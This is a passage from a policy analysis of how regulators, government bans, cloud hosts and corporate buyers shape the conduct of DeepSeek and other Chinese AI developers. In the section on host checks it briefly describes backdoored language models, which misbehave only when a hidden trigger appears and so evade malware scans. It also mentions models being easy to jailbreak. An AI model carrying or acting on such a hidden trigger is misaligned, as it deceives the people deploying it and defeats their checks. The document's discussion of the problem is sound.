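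Chinese law is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's changes, because companies from three countries responded to the same demand with similar warnings. AGCM also applied the same standard to a European company, so DeepSeek's nationality did not cause the demand or prevent a settlement.

The companies differed mainly in what they already had in place and how soon they made offers. Mistral already had a help page about hallucinations and made its first offer on 29 July 2025, according to AGCM's decision on the company. DeepSeek had less in place and made its offer about six weeks later. It was also the only one of the three to promise technical work on hallucinations.

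### Whether DeepSeek kept its promises to AGCM

DeepSeek's 90 days ended in mid-March 2026, counting from the date of the decision. On 30 April AGCM announced the outcome of the three cases in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), saying that permanent warnings "have therefore been added" below the chat windows. This is the best public evidence that DeepSeek has added its warning, although the statement covers all three companies and AGCM may have been summarising what they had agreed to do.

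AGCM does not appear to have published DeepSeek's compliance report or reopened the case. Outsiders can check the warning and the Italian terms on DeepSeek's website, but not the staff training.

DeepSeek may face further demands in Italy. AGCM had asked the communications regulator, AGCom, for an opinion on the case. AGCom replied that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces in Italy. It also reserved the right to act. AGCM disagreed, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. DeepSeek could therefore settle with one Italian regulator while still blocked by another, and then face a case from a third.

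### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators

Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's behaviour "selective engagement". They argue that the company cooperated in South Korea because the PIPC could impose serious consequences for refusing, Korean rules on local representatives made the company easier to hold to account, and the market probably mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country. The PIPC had already ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay.

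The difference in leverage does not explain why DeepSeek later cooperated with AGCM. DeepSeek had no office in Italy and had already withdrawn its app from the Italian app stores, yet it negotiated with AGCM for months and accepted binding commitments.

The difficulty of each demand helps to explain why DeepSeek met some and not others. Appointing a representative, translating some terms and adding a warning are easy, and DeepSeek eventually did or agreed to do all three. It did not meet Berlin's harder demand, which was either to leave the German app stores or to change how it handled German users' data. Stopping the transfer of prompts to Volcano falls in between, because DeepSeek had to change how its service worked but, according to the PIPC, had not needed to send the full text.

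Experience probably mattered too. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, and a dozen or more authorities contacted it within weeks. Christakis and Raj accept that some of its failures may have happened because its team was overwhelmed, not because of a strategy. The timing would fit that explanation, since in April 2025 DeepSeek was working closely with the PIPC but did not acknowledge AGCM's notice, and by September it had a representative in Vienna and lawyers in Milan.

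### Which changes reached users elsewhere

Most of the changes applied to one country, region or language. The table leaves out the EU representative and the staff training, which do not directly change what users see or what the model does.

| Change | Main pressure | Layer | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European section of the privacy policy | Italy's Garante | Disclosure about data | European Economic Area, Switzerland and UK |
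| Korean privacy policy and right to refuse transfers | South Korea | Disclosure and product | South Korea |
| Training opt-out | South Korea | Product | South Korea; not in the European terms in January 2026 |
| No more prompts sent to Volcano | South Korea | Product | South Korea; elsewhere unclear |
| Age check | South Korea | Product | South Korea; elsewhere unclear |
| Security fixes | South Korea | Security of the service | Probably worldwide |
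| Warnings about false answers | Italy's AGCM | Product | Anyone who writes in Italian |
| Italian terms of use | Italy's AGCM | Disclosure | Users with an Italian internet address |
| Technical work on hallucinations | Italy's AGCM | Model-level | Worldwide if it changes the model; unconfirmed |

DeepSeek had little difficulty applying the changes to some users and not others. Under the Italian commitments, the chatbot shows the warning in Italian to anyone who writes in Italian, wherever they are, but chooses the language of the terms of use by the user's IP address. Someone writing in Italian from Switzerland would therefore see the new warning but might not get the Italian terms, while someone writing in French from Paris would get neither. AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first national customisation of DeepSeek's site, although the company had published its Korean privacy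 annex months earlier.

Terms written after one regulator's case can still spread to other countries. DeepSeek added the European section of its privacy policy after an Italian order, but the section covers about thirty countries. By the end of April 2025, DeepSeek had also published a Japanese version of the policy. Once a company has written separate terms for one market, it can adapt them for the next with little extra work.

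The security fixes, which included better control over access to DeepSeek's development systems, are the most likely to have helped users worldwide. If DeepSeek uses the same systems to serve several countries, it could not easily have fixed them for Koreans alone.

People who download DeepSeek's weights or use another host would benefit only if the technical work on hallucinations made a later model more accurate.

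### Real gains, but not model safety

These changes can protect people from harm. DeepSeek no longer sends a ByteDance affiliate the text that Korean users type in, which might include a medical history or a company's plans. An Italian asking about a drug dose should now see a reminder, in Italian, to check the answer. Christakis and Raj, who are otherwise critical of DeepSeek, call its steps meaningful and think the Korean case shows it can fix serious problems when it chooses to.

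The main objection is that privacy notices and disclaimers do not make the model safer. A model that would help someone write malicious software will still do so if it carries a clearer warning. The regulators also relied partly on DeepSeek's own reports, so it is hard to know whether the company followed its new policies. Warnings help only if people read them, and neither DeepSeek nor AGCM has published evidence that users check more answers than before.

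Regulators can reasonably reply that they asked for what their laws allow. Privacy authorities protect personal data, and AGCM protects consumers from misleading practices. None of them asked DeepSeek to test whether its models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or to train its models to refuse such requests, so the company never had to choose between doing that work and losing a market. The AI Office can now make such demands if DeepSeek has systemic-risk duties for one of its models. This testing and training would cost far more than a translation or a warning, and DeepSeek's response to Berlin suggests it may refuse a costly demand when it expects to keep its users anyway.

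## Government bans on DeepSeek and their effect on incentives

While privacy and consumer regulators were telling DeepSeek what to change, other authorities barred their own staff from using it. Few of these authorities said how the company could regain access, so the bans give it little direct reason to make its models safer. The bans also seem to have driven away few users, so they do little to weaken DeepSeek's reasons to comply with regulators elsewhere.

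### Which governments banned DeepSeek

Texas was the first US state to ban DeepSeek, less than two weeks after the company released R1. GovTech's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?* gives the reasons officials offered in Texas, New York and Virginia, and Insurance Journal lists most of the national bans. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ban is the most recent and the broadest in the table.

| Government | Date | What the ban covers | Stated reason |
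|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek and other apps linked to China, on state devices | Espionage by the Chinese Communist Party |
| South Korean ministries | Early February 2025 | Access from government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| Australia | Early February 2025 | DeepSeek on all government devices | Security risks |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | DeepSeek's service, in government departments | Security risk; also censorship and data ending up in China |
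| New York | 10 February 2025 | The app, on state devices | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | All DeepSeek applications, on state equipment and networks | Security flaws and Chinese government access to data |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | All DeepSeek services, in public administration | Data security |
| Netherlands | Confirmed in late July 2025 | The app, for civil servants | Policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme |
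| US civilian agencies (DHS) | 24 July 2026, published 20 October | All products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, and other companies' products built with its models | Possible transfer of sensitive data to China; malware |

### The app, the company's products or the model

The narrowest bans, such as the Dutch one for civil servants, cover only the app. Dutch civil servants could still use DeepSeek's model through another company's service, unless another rule forbids it. Texas put DeepSeek on a list with the social media apps RedNote and Lemon8 and the investment apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. Because the list includes investment apps, it is very unlikely to be based on how safely a chatbot answers questions.

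The Governor of Virginia's executive order *EO 46* goes further, covering DeepSeek's app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek". It applies to employees and to contractors using state equipment, and it bars anyone, including visitors, from using these apps over the state's wireless networks. Staff had one day to delete them. But the order appears to allow programs that other companies build on DeepSeek's weights, because DeepSeek did not develop those programs. The Czech ban on DeepSeek's services also seems not to cover weights that an agency runs on its own server.

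Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued its order under a 2018 law on security risks in the government's supply chain. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove any of their products already in use. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not apply to agencies' national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions.

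A copy of R1 on an American cloud company's servers would presumably fall under the order, even if no data reached China. Such copies will be hard to find. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. An agency may not know which model runs inside a supplier's software, just as Cursor's users did not know at first that its Composer 2 model came from Kimi K2.5.

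Some lawmakers want to exclude all Chinese models from government. In early 2025, legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed barring DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In June 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries out of federal agencies. The bill made exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

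None of the bans in the table stops the public from using DeepSeek. Even the DHS order leaves American businesses and individuals free to use it (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration debated barring Americans from DeepSeek's services, but it had not done so by the time of the order. In June 2026 it also held off adding DeepSeek to its trade blacklists, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). The main blacklist, the Entity List, which already included Zhipu, restricts what American companies can sell to a listed company but does not stop Americans from using that company's models.

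### Reasons DeepSeek could remove and reasons it could not

Virginia's reasons include both kinds. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* describes three flaws that the order takes from security studies: DeepSeek sent data unencrypted, people could easily trick the model into ignoring its safety training (jailbreaking), and the model failed to block harmful prompts. DeepSeek could fix or at least reduce all three. Encrypting data is routine, while better resistance to jailbreaking would take new safety training. Of the reasons in the table, only Virginia's concern how the model responds to dangerous requests.

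Virginia also objected that the Chinese government might get access to users' data. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law or end the offensive cyber programme that the Dutch policy refers to. Texas's fear of Communist Party espionage is also more about the Chinese state than the app itself.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek could resolve complaints about data storage and censorship. It could keep foreign users' data abroad, but Chinese authorities might still order the parent company to hand it over. Answering political questions more openly might get the company into trouble at home. Australia's published reason, security risks, is too general to show whether DeepSeek could address it.

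Some complaints concern what DeepSeek has already done. In April 2025, the House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had used data from OpenAI's ChatGPT to train its low-cost models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. DeepSeek could avoid such data in future models, but it cannot remove the data from models people have already downloaded.

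A ban encourages DeepSeek to improve its practice only if fixing the problems cited would end the ban. Virginia criticised specific flaws but banned everything DeepSeek develops, so an encrypted app with a well-defended model would still be banned. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, a Senate bill to ban DeepSeek from federal agencies explicitly covers any successor service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns, so an improved successor would be banned too.

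Virginia could have rewarded improvement by lifting its ban on the DeepSeek app once an independent test showed that the app encrypted data and resisted common jailbreaks. The state could have kept a separate rule against sending official information to China, since that risk would remain.

DHS gave DeepSeek less information about what to fix. The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the ban to concern that government employees' use of DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, adds the risk of malware. Yet according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), the department did not specify the threats. These accounts are compatible if DHS named kinds of risk without giving the evidence for them. A developer told only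 that "malware" is a risk cannot tell whether the concern is its app, its official weights or copies that someone else has modified.

The 2018 law leaves a company some room to change its conduct. Before DHS issues an order, a federal council recommends it, and the company then has 30 days to object. The council may describe steps that could lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but it does not have to. There is no public sign that it described any to DeepSeek.

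### Whether bans remove the reward for complying

The argument against bans is that a company will not pay for safety work if governments exclude it anyway. This is largely right for sales to US civilian agencies. DeepSeek could spend heavily on safety training and still sell them nothing unless it persuaded DHS to withdraw the order or an agency to request an exception.

But governments are a small part of the market. US civilian agencies employ at most about 1% of American workers, and many officials who used DeepSeek probably used the free app, which earned the company nothing. In the invented example from the theory section, a ban would have to remove more than a third of the market before complying stopped being worthwhile.

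A ban on government use could make complying no longer worthwhile if private buyers followed the government's lead. A bank, for example, might reasonably decide that software its government considers too risky is too risky for its customers' records. If official use is a tenth of the market, complying stops being worthwhile once private buyers who make up about another 23% of the market leave.

The effect on DeepSeek depends on how private buyers interpret the ban. A bank that thinks the problem is weak encryption can ask DeepSeek for a fix and stay if it gets one, but a bank that thinks the problem is Chinese law will probably switch to another model. A ban that names specific flaws can therefore lead private customers to reward better practice, even if the government never lifts it.

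*DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that DHS signed the order on 24 July 2026 but did not disclose it until October. This secrecy weakened the order as a warning, because private companies could not take it into account for almost three months.

The bans' inconsistency also weakens their effect on incentives. Jim Coyle of the security company Lookout told GovTech that millions of apps communicate with servers in China, while states focus on a few well-known ones. Coyle would block such communication in general. That rule would reward developers for keeping data out of China, because their apps would still work.

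Bans on the app may also push users towards local hosting, in which an agency or a Western company runs the weights itself. This protects users' data but gives DeepSeek little incentive to make its app safer, because a safer app could not win those users back.

Local hosting doesn't change how the model answers. For *Europe, we have a problem*, the French writer Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about topics such as Tibet, Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre, and collected more than 4,400 answers. Zhipu's GLM, which the French developer Mistral also offers, repeated propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English.

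When Mendès France asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed in 69 of 70 answers, but it never did so in French or English. A ban on Chinese models would exclude GLM and allow Mistral Medium, though a test of their answers in Chinese would reveal problems with both. These results come from one writer's own test, which used questions chosen because they are sensitive in Beijing, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

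Device bans also do not stop people from using a model to attack others. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee says that, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Only work on the model itself, such as testing for dangerous cyber abilities before release, could have made it less useful to the attacker, and device bans do not require such work.

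### DeepSeek's conduct and its users after the bans

South Korea provides the best evidence on whether device bans stop a company from cooperating with regulators. Ministries had already blocked DeepSeek when the privacy regulator was negotiating with it. The company still made many of the changes the regulator wanted, because the ministries' bans did not prevent it from serving the public.

DeepSeek kept making such changes after more governments had banned it. It agreed to consumer commitments in Italy in December 2025, months after the Dutch and Czech bans, and later published a training-data summary under the EU AI Act. Most of these steps required little of the company, so they cannot show whether bans discouraged more demanding ones. Zhipu published its EU summary for GLM-5 while on the US Entity List, which also suggests that a company restricted by one government may still follow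 another's rules.

Nothing suggests that DeepSeek made any of these changes to get a device ban lifted, and no government seems to have lifted one because the company's conduct improved. South Korea's industry ministry described its block as temporary but does not appear to have tied lifting it to specific changes.

Usage figures show no clear effect from the bans. DeepSeek's downloads rose steeply in the nine months after R1 came out, a period that includes most of the bans in the table. Chinese models' share of visits to chatbot websites fell after peaking in early 2025, but it would probably have fallen without the bans, because interest in R1 had been unusually high and American developers released strong new models.

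These figures are too broad to isolate the effect of a ban. A better test would compare private use in Virginia with private use in a similar state without a ban, before and after February 2025. For the DHS order, researchers could check whether companies that sell to the government dropped DeepSeek faster than their competitors after October 2026.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, offered Britain much more openness than any Chinese AI developer is known to have offered a foreign government. In 2010 it opened and funded an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined Huawei's source code and equipment. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the centre's work.

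In its 2019 report, the board described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to Britain were manageable. Inspectors also struggled to confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. British cyber security officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering.

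In January 2020 the British government kept Huawei out of the core of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the less sensitive parts. In May the United States tightened its restrictions on the chips Huawei could use. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for future equipment built with replacement chips. In July the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and, by the end of 2027, to remove what they already had.

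A Chinese AI developer could reasonably conclude from this that openness doesn't protect its access to foreign markets. Huawei let inspectors in, they published its weaknesses, and it lost the 5G market anyway. The final decision followed an American measure that Huawei could not have prevented by improving its code. A developer that expects the same treatment will hesitate to show its safety tests to the AI Office.

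But openness also helped Huawei sell equipment in Britain for about ten years, including after American lawmakers called it a threat in 2012. Huawei never fully passed the inspections, so the case cannot show how Britain would have treated a company that did. For most of that time, the inspections made Huawei's access depend on its conduct. Britain then replaced this condition with a restriction that Huawei could not satisfy.

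AI developers would reveal less by cooperating with governments than Huawei did, at least if they publish their model weights. A government can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. It needs the developer's help mainly to learn how the model was trained, what the developer's own tests found and how the developer protects unreleased models. A developer might withhold this information if it expected a ban whatever it disclosed.

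The US House committees draw a different lesson from Huawei, arguing that Washington acted too late. Small and rural American phone companies kept buying Huawei equipment after the 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be even harder to trace and remove. Acting early may save money, but it means excluding a company before anyone knows whether it would have met a condition for market access.

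### European tests and an American proposal

In October 2026, two EU bodies confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *EU’s cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (2026). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, is running them on its own secure computers. Its study of the models' capabilities, limitations and risks also covers leading American and European models. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, is testing "a couple" of Chinese models.

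The Joint Research Centre's tests are far from an endorsement. The Commission doesn't plan to use the models in its daily work, and an official said that safety and security were not the tests' main focus. But the Centre is evaluating how the models perform instead of excluding them for being Chinese, and it is testing Western models in the same study. Mendès France reports that Chinese models run on French state computers, so some European officials may already be using them for ordinary work.

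Testing alone does not reward developers, because good results would not win them a contract with the Commission. It also requires nothing of them, since the Joint Research Centre has not asked them for special access. The tests could matter more if the results reach the AI Office, which can order a developer to reduce a model's risks. The European Commission (2026) promised in July to help set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI that would support the AI Office's regulatory work. If that happens, bad results could lead to a specific demand that a developer could avoid with good ones.

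On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a much wider exclusion, which would bar models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their 12 recommendations also include an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the components in an AI product.

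The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. This could produce useful evidence about safety. But as Smalley describes the proposals, the ban depends on where a developer is based, so a Chinese model could do better than an American one in every test and still be banned.

The proposal would affect far more of the market than device bans do. The US government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and its suppliers include large cloud companies that sell access to AI models. A supplier could still use Chinese models outside its federal work, but it would have to prove that it kept them separate from that work. Many suppliers might find it simpler to drop Chinese models altogether. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide for the same reason, to avoid maintaining two versions of a product, but here that choice would exclude Chinese models from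 private products as well.

The committees also recommend working with allies. If European governments adopted a similar ban, the AI Act would lose some of its influence over Chinese developers, because complying with it would give them access to a smaller market. In September, before the report, Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such publicity could still reward safer conduct if officials updated it when a developer fixed a flaw, since private buyers would then have a reason to return.

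## Western cloud hosts and business customers: who does the safety work

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Chinese models. When Microsoft finds that one of these models is less safe than competing models, it still sells it, but adds a filter and a warning. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the best-documented American users, pay the Chinese developers nothing and so have little leverage over them. New licences that require large commercial users to negotiate could give hosts and buyers more influence, but no host or buyer is known to have used one to ask for a safer model.

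### Which models the hosts sell

Amazon offers the widest choice of Chinese models. On 12 August 2026, its Bedrock service ran 18 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a staff reference page at Amazon's cloud division (AWS, 2026). Bedrock lacked most of these developers' newest models. For example, it had Kimi K2.5 but not K3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 but not V4. Customers who wanted the newer models could load the weights onto machines they rented from Amazon. Bedrock has since added GLM 5.3, according to AWS's *Z.AI* page.

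Google runs far fewer Chinese models. On 21 October 2026 Google Cloud retired 12 of them from its managed service, leaving only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.2. It retired four other models on the same day, including OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and Meta's Llama 3.3, and told customers how to run the retired models themselves. The retirements look like routine removal of older models rather than a judgement on Chinese ones.

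Microsoft sells several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, directly through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for others, also sells Chinese models through Foundry. The AI Wire's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 became available on Foundry through Fireworks in July, within weeks of its release.

Zhipu's place on the US Entity List has not stopped Amazon or Google from hosting its GLM models.

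### What the hosts check

Microsoft gives the fullest account of its checks. It scans the files of its most visible models for malware and known vulnerabilities, looks for hidden code that contacts outside servers, and checks whether anyone has tampered with the models' layers. For DeepSeek's R1, Microsoft's experts also examined the source code and attacked the system to find weaknesses. Microsoft (2025) said R1 had also gone through automated tests of its behavior.

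Google relies partly on Hugging Face, which scans the models it offers for malware. Google Cloud blocks any model that fails the scan but only labels those that look suspicious, and customers can still run them.

A developer must pass these scans to reach a host's customers, since one whose files contained malware would lose its place in the catalogue. But a developer that publishes clean files already meets this condition. The scans also can't show whether a model is trustworthy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can train a model to misbehave only when it encounters a certain trigger. A scanner then has no malicious code to find, because the bad behaviour is in the weights.

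Microsoft treats poor safety behaviour much more leniently than malware. On its model card for customers, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Microsoft says that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on tests of safety and resistance to jailbreaking. Microsoft had given the same warning on its cards for *DeepSeek V3*, released a year earlier, and *DeepSeek V3.1*, released in between, but it went on selling each new version.

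The repeated warning does not prove that DeepSeek made no progress on safety, because a model can improve and still trail its rivals. The May 2025 update to R1 is clearer evidence of a lack of progress. According to Microsoft, researchers found that the update scored about the same as the original R1 on safety and jailbreaking, and below other models. Yet on its *All AI models* page, Microsoft credits the same update with better reasoning, fewer hallucinations and better use of software tools, which are improvements that most customers notice and pay for.

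The fall in hallucinations fits what DeepSeek later told Italy's competition authority, that it had already been working on the problem.

Microsoft has also given such a warning about an American model, telling customers to run their own tests before using xAI's Grok 4.3, because of safety and jailbreaking concerns (Microsoft, 2026).

### One model from release to application

All three hosts have sold DeepSeek-V3.2, so it shows how the safety work is divided. Suppose an insurer uses it on Microsoft's cloud to answer customers' questions about claims.

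| Safety task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | DeepSeek, which supplied no description of its methods for Microsoft's card |
| Testing the model for harmful content and jailbreaking | Microsoft and outside researchers |
| Keeping customers' data away from DeepSeek | Microsoft, which runs the model on its own servers |
| Filtering questions and answers | Microsoft by default; the insurer can change the settings |
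| Testing the finished claims assistant | The insurer |
| Deciding what the assistant can do, such as approve a payment | The insurer |
| Watching for problems after launch | The insurer |
| Correcting a weakness in the weights | DeepSeek in a later version, or anyone willing to retrain the model |

Microsoft's card mentions no test of whether V3.2 could help someone build a weapon. The insurer has no reason to run such a test, because its customers ask about insurance claims.

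The same insurer would have more to do on Amazon's service. AWS offers filters called Guardrails for DeepSeek's R1, but the customer chooses and configures them. AWS also tells customers who use open models to check for bias and monitor the results. On Google's service, the insurer would have had to move to a newer model by 21 October 2026 or start running DeepSeek's V3.2 itself.

The same model can come with different protections within one catalogue, depending on which version a customer buys. Microsoft manages the DeepSeek-V4-Pro it sells directly, but if the insurer buys the Fireworks version, its data leaves Microsoft's systems and Microsoft's commitments on data location no longer apply, according to Microsoft's *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* card. The insurer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

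Microsoft has also listed models whose developers left most of the safety section empty. On its *Kimi-K2.6* card, the entry for safety evaluations reads "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft had evidently looked at the model, since it warns that K2.6 is more likely than usual to reproduce protected material and recommends a filter. Moonshot may have run tests that it didn't send, but it did not need to fill in that entry to get K2.6 into the catalogue.

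DeepSeek gave businesses somewhat more information when it released V4. Its technical documentation covers the licence, the intended uses, how to build V4 into other products and, in general terms, where the training data came from (DeepSeek, 2026). The headings closely follow the documentation form in the EU's general-purpose AI code, which DeepSeek has not signed. This suggests that EU rules influenced what it tells business customers. But the document contains no results from safety tests.

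Sometimes a host changes the model itself. Microsoft retrained R1 to fill gaps in what it would tell users and to improve its protections against harm, then released the result as MAI-DS-R1. Developers normally do their own safety training, but in this case Microsoft did it and DeepSeek did not have to change anything. Customers who chose the original R1 did not benefit from the retraining.

### Audits, certificates, data location and liability

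Large companies usually ask a software supplier for proof that it is secure before they sign a contract. In the United States, the most common proof is a SOC 2 report. An independent auditor examines whether the supplier's controls protect customers' data, either on a single date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2). The auditor might check that former employees lose access to the supplier's systems.

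ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers who is responsible for AI risks, how the organisation assesses them and how it corrects problems. A certificate means an outside body has checked these procedures. The certifier does not test whether a particular model refuses dangerous requests, so a certified company could still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

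Google Cloud's *Use open models* page explains that the certifications for Google's AI service still apply when a customer uses an open model through it. The page refers customers to the model card or the publisher for details about the model. A bank can therefore use GLM 5.2 on a certified service even if no one has audited Z.ai.

If MiniMax had a SOC 2 report for its API, a foreign company that sends data to that API could rely on it, but the report would be of little use to a company that runs MiniMax's weights on Amazon. Procurement demands should therefore affect developers most when they sell their own service to foreign businesses, as MiniMax does. They mainly improve data handling and internal procedures.

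Hosts can also meet customers' demands about where their data is stored and processed. In October 2025, AWS announced that DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen coding model would run in Jakarta as well as Ohio, partly so that customers could comply with laws that require data to stay in the country (*DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions*, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek did not have to open a data centre. Google stores data in the region the customer picks but may process it elsewhere, which could rule the service out for some banks and hospitals.

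Liability is harder to pass to a supplier. DeepSeek's MIT licence provides the model "as is" and disclaims responsibility for any damage. Under a contract with a host, the customer gets support and can hold the host to account if the service fails, but still bears much of the risk of bad answers. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page, for example, makes users responsible for adding guardrails before putting the model into a product.

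### What American buyers checked

The House committees' investigation provides the most detailed public information on how American companies use Chinese models. It began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. In *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Jones (2026) reports that the committees asked why the companies had chosen these models and what contact they had with the Chinese developers. The committees added DoorDash to the investigation in July.

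Airbnb uses Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that he preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025).

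DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 running each. It told the committees that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

These companies clearly tested whether the models worked. The House Homeland Security Committee reviewed their internal evaluation records and cites price, customisation and performance as the reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models. The main safeguard in press accounts of the investigation is that Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States. Airbnb arranged this without help from Alibaba, and the committees accept that it greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

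None of the press accounts mentions a buyer asking a Chinese developer for test results or a safer model. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract under which they could ask. Anysphere, which used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to build Composer 2, did not make the same statement about payments, so it may have had an agreement with Moonshot.

Research on Chinese factories found that those with multinational customers did more to control their pollution. Those customers could take their orders elsewhere. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, has no orders to cancel. If it stopped using them, Alibaba would lose a famous user but no licensing or hosting revenue.

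Some businesses cannot ask a model's maker for anything because they do not know which model they are using. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by longform.social, says companies' usual checks on suppliers do not track which model a product is built on or who has retrained it. Cursor's customers could have questioned Moonshot about K2.5 only after an outside developer recognised the model in Cursor's product.

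Cost drove adoption, and a buyer who chose a model mainly for its price is unlikely to pay its developer for safety work. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, went further, telling Smalley that companies will "as always" ignore safety to cut costs. That is too sweeping, since Airbnb kept its data in the United States and Microsoft's customers get filters by default.

### Europe after the June export restriction

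European companies became more interested in Chinese models after the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The US government later withdrew the restriction, but European customers had already seen that they could suddenly lose access to a foreign supplier. President Emmanuel Macron of France raised this risk at that month's G7 summit, in front of President Trump and the heads of AI companies, according to Huxiu.

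An open-weight model removes much of this risk, because nobody can switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. It is also cheap. Huxiu reports that the software company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. With savings this large, a company could pay for its own filters and tests and still spend far less than before, which helps to explain why buyers accept a model with weaker safety training.

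The independence that attracts European buyers also limits their influence, since a company that runs its own copy usually pays the developer nothing.

Siemens, which is building Qwen into its industrial software, is in a stronger position. It has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Huxiu. Because Siemens deals with Alibaba directly and is a well-known industrial partner for it, Siemens could ask for test results, advance notice of model changes or promises about data. Huxiu mentions no such terms and describes the benefits to Siemens as lower costs and keeping control of its AI within Europe.

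Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks Chinese open models are more attractive to Europe than ever but warns that Europe cannot depend on them. Beijing could also limit the supply. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to let developers release basic models freely, review advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Developers might then do more safety testing to pass China's review, which would benefit foreign buyers even though they had not asked for the testing.

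### Do buyers raise standards or fill the gaps?

Microsoft's treatment of DeepSeek shows no sign that foreign buyers are raising Chinese developers' standards. If they were, hosts would refuse or delay models with poor safety results, and developers would fix the weaknesses that hosts had publicised. Microsoft kept listing new versions of DeepSeek's models, and its warning stayed the same for a year.

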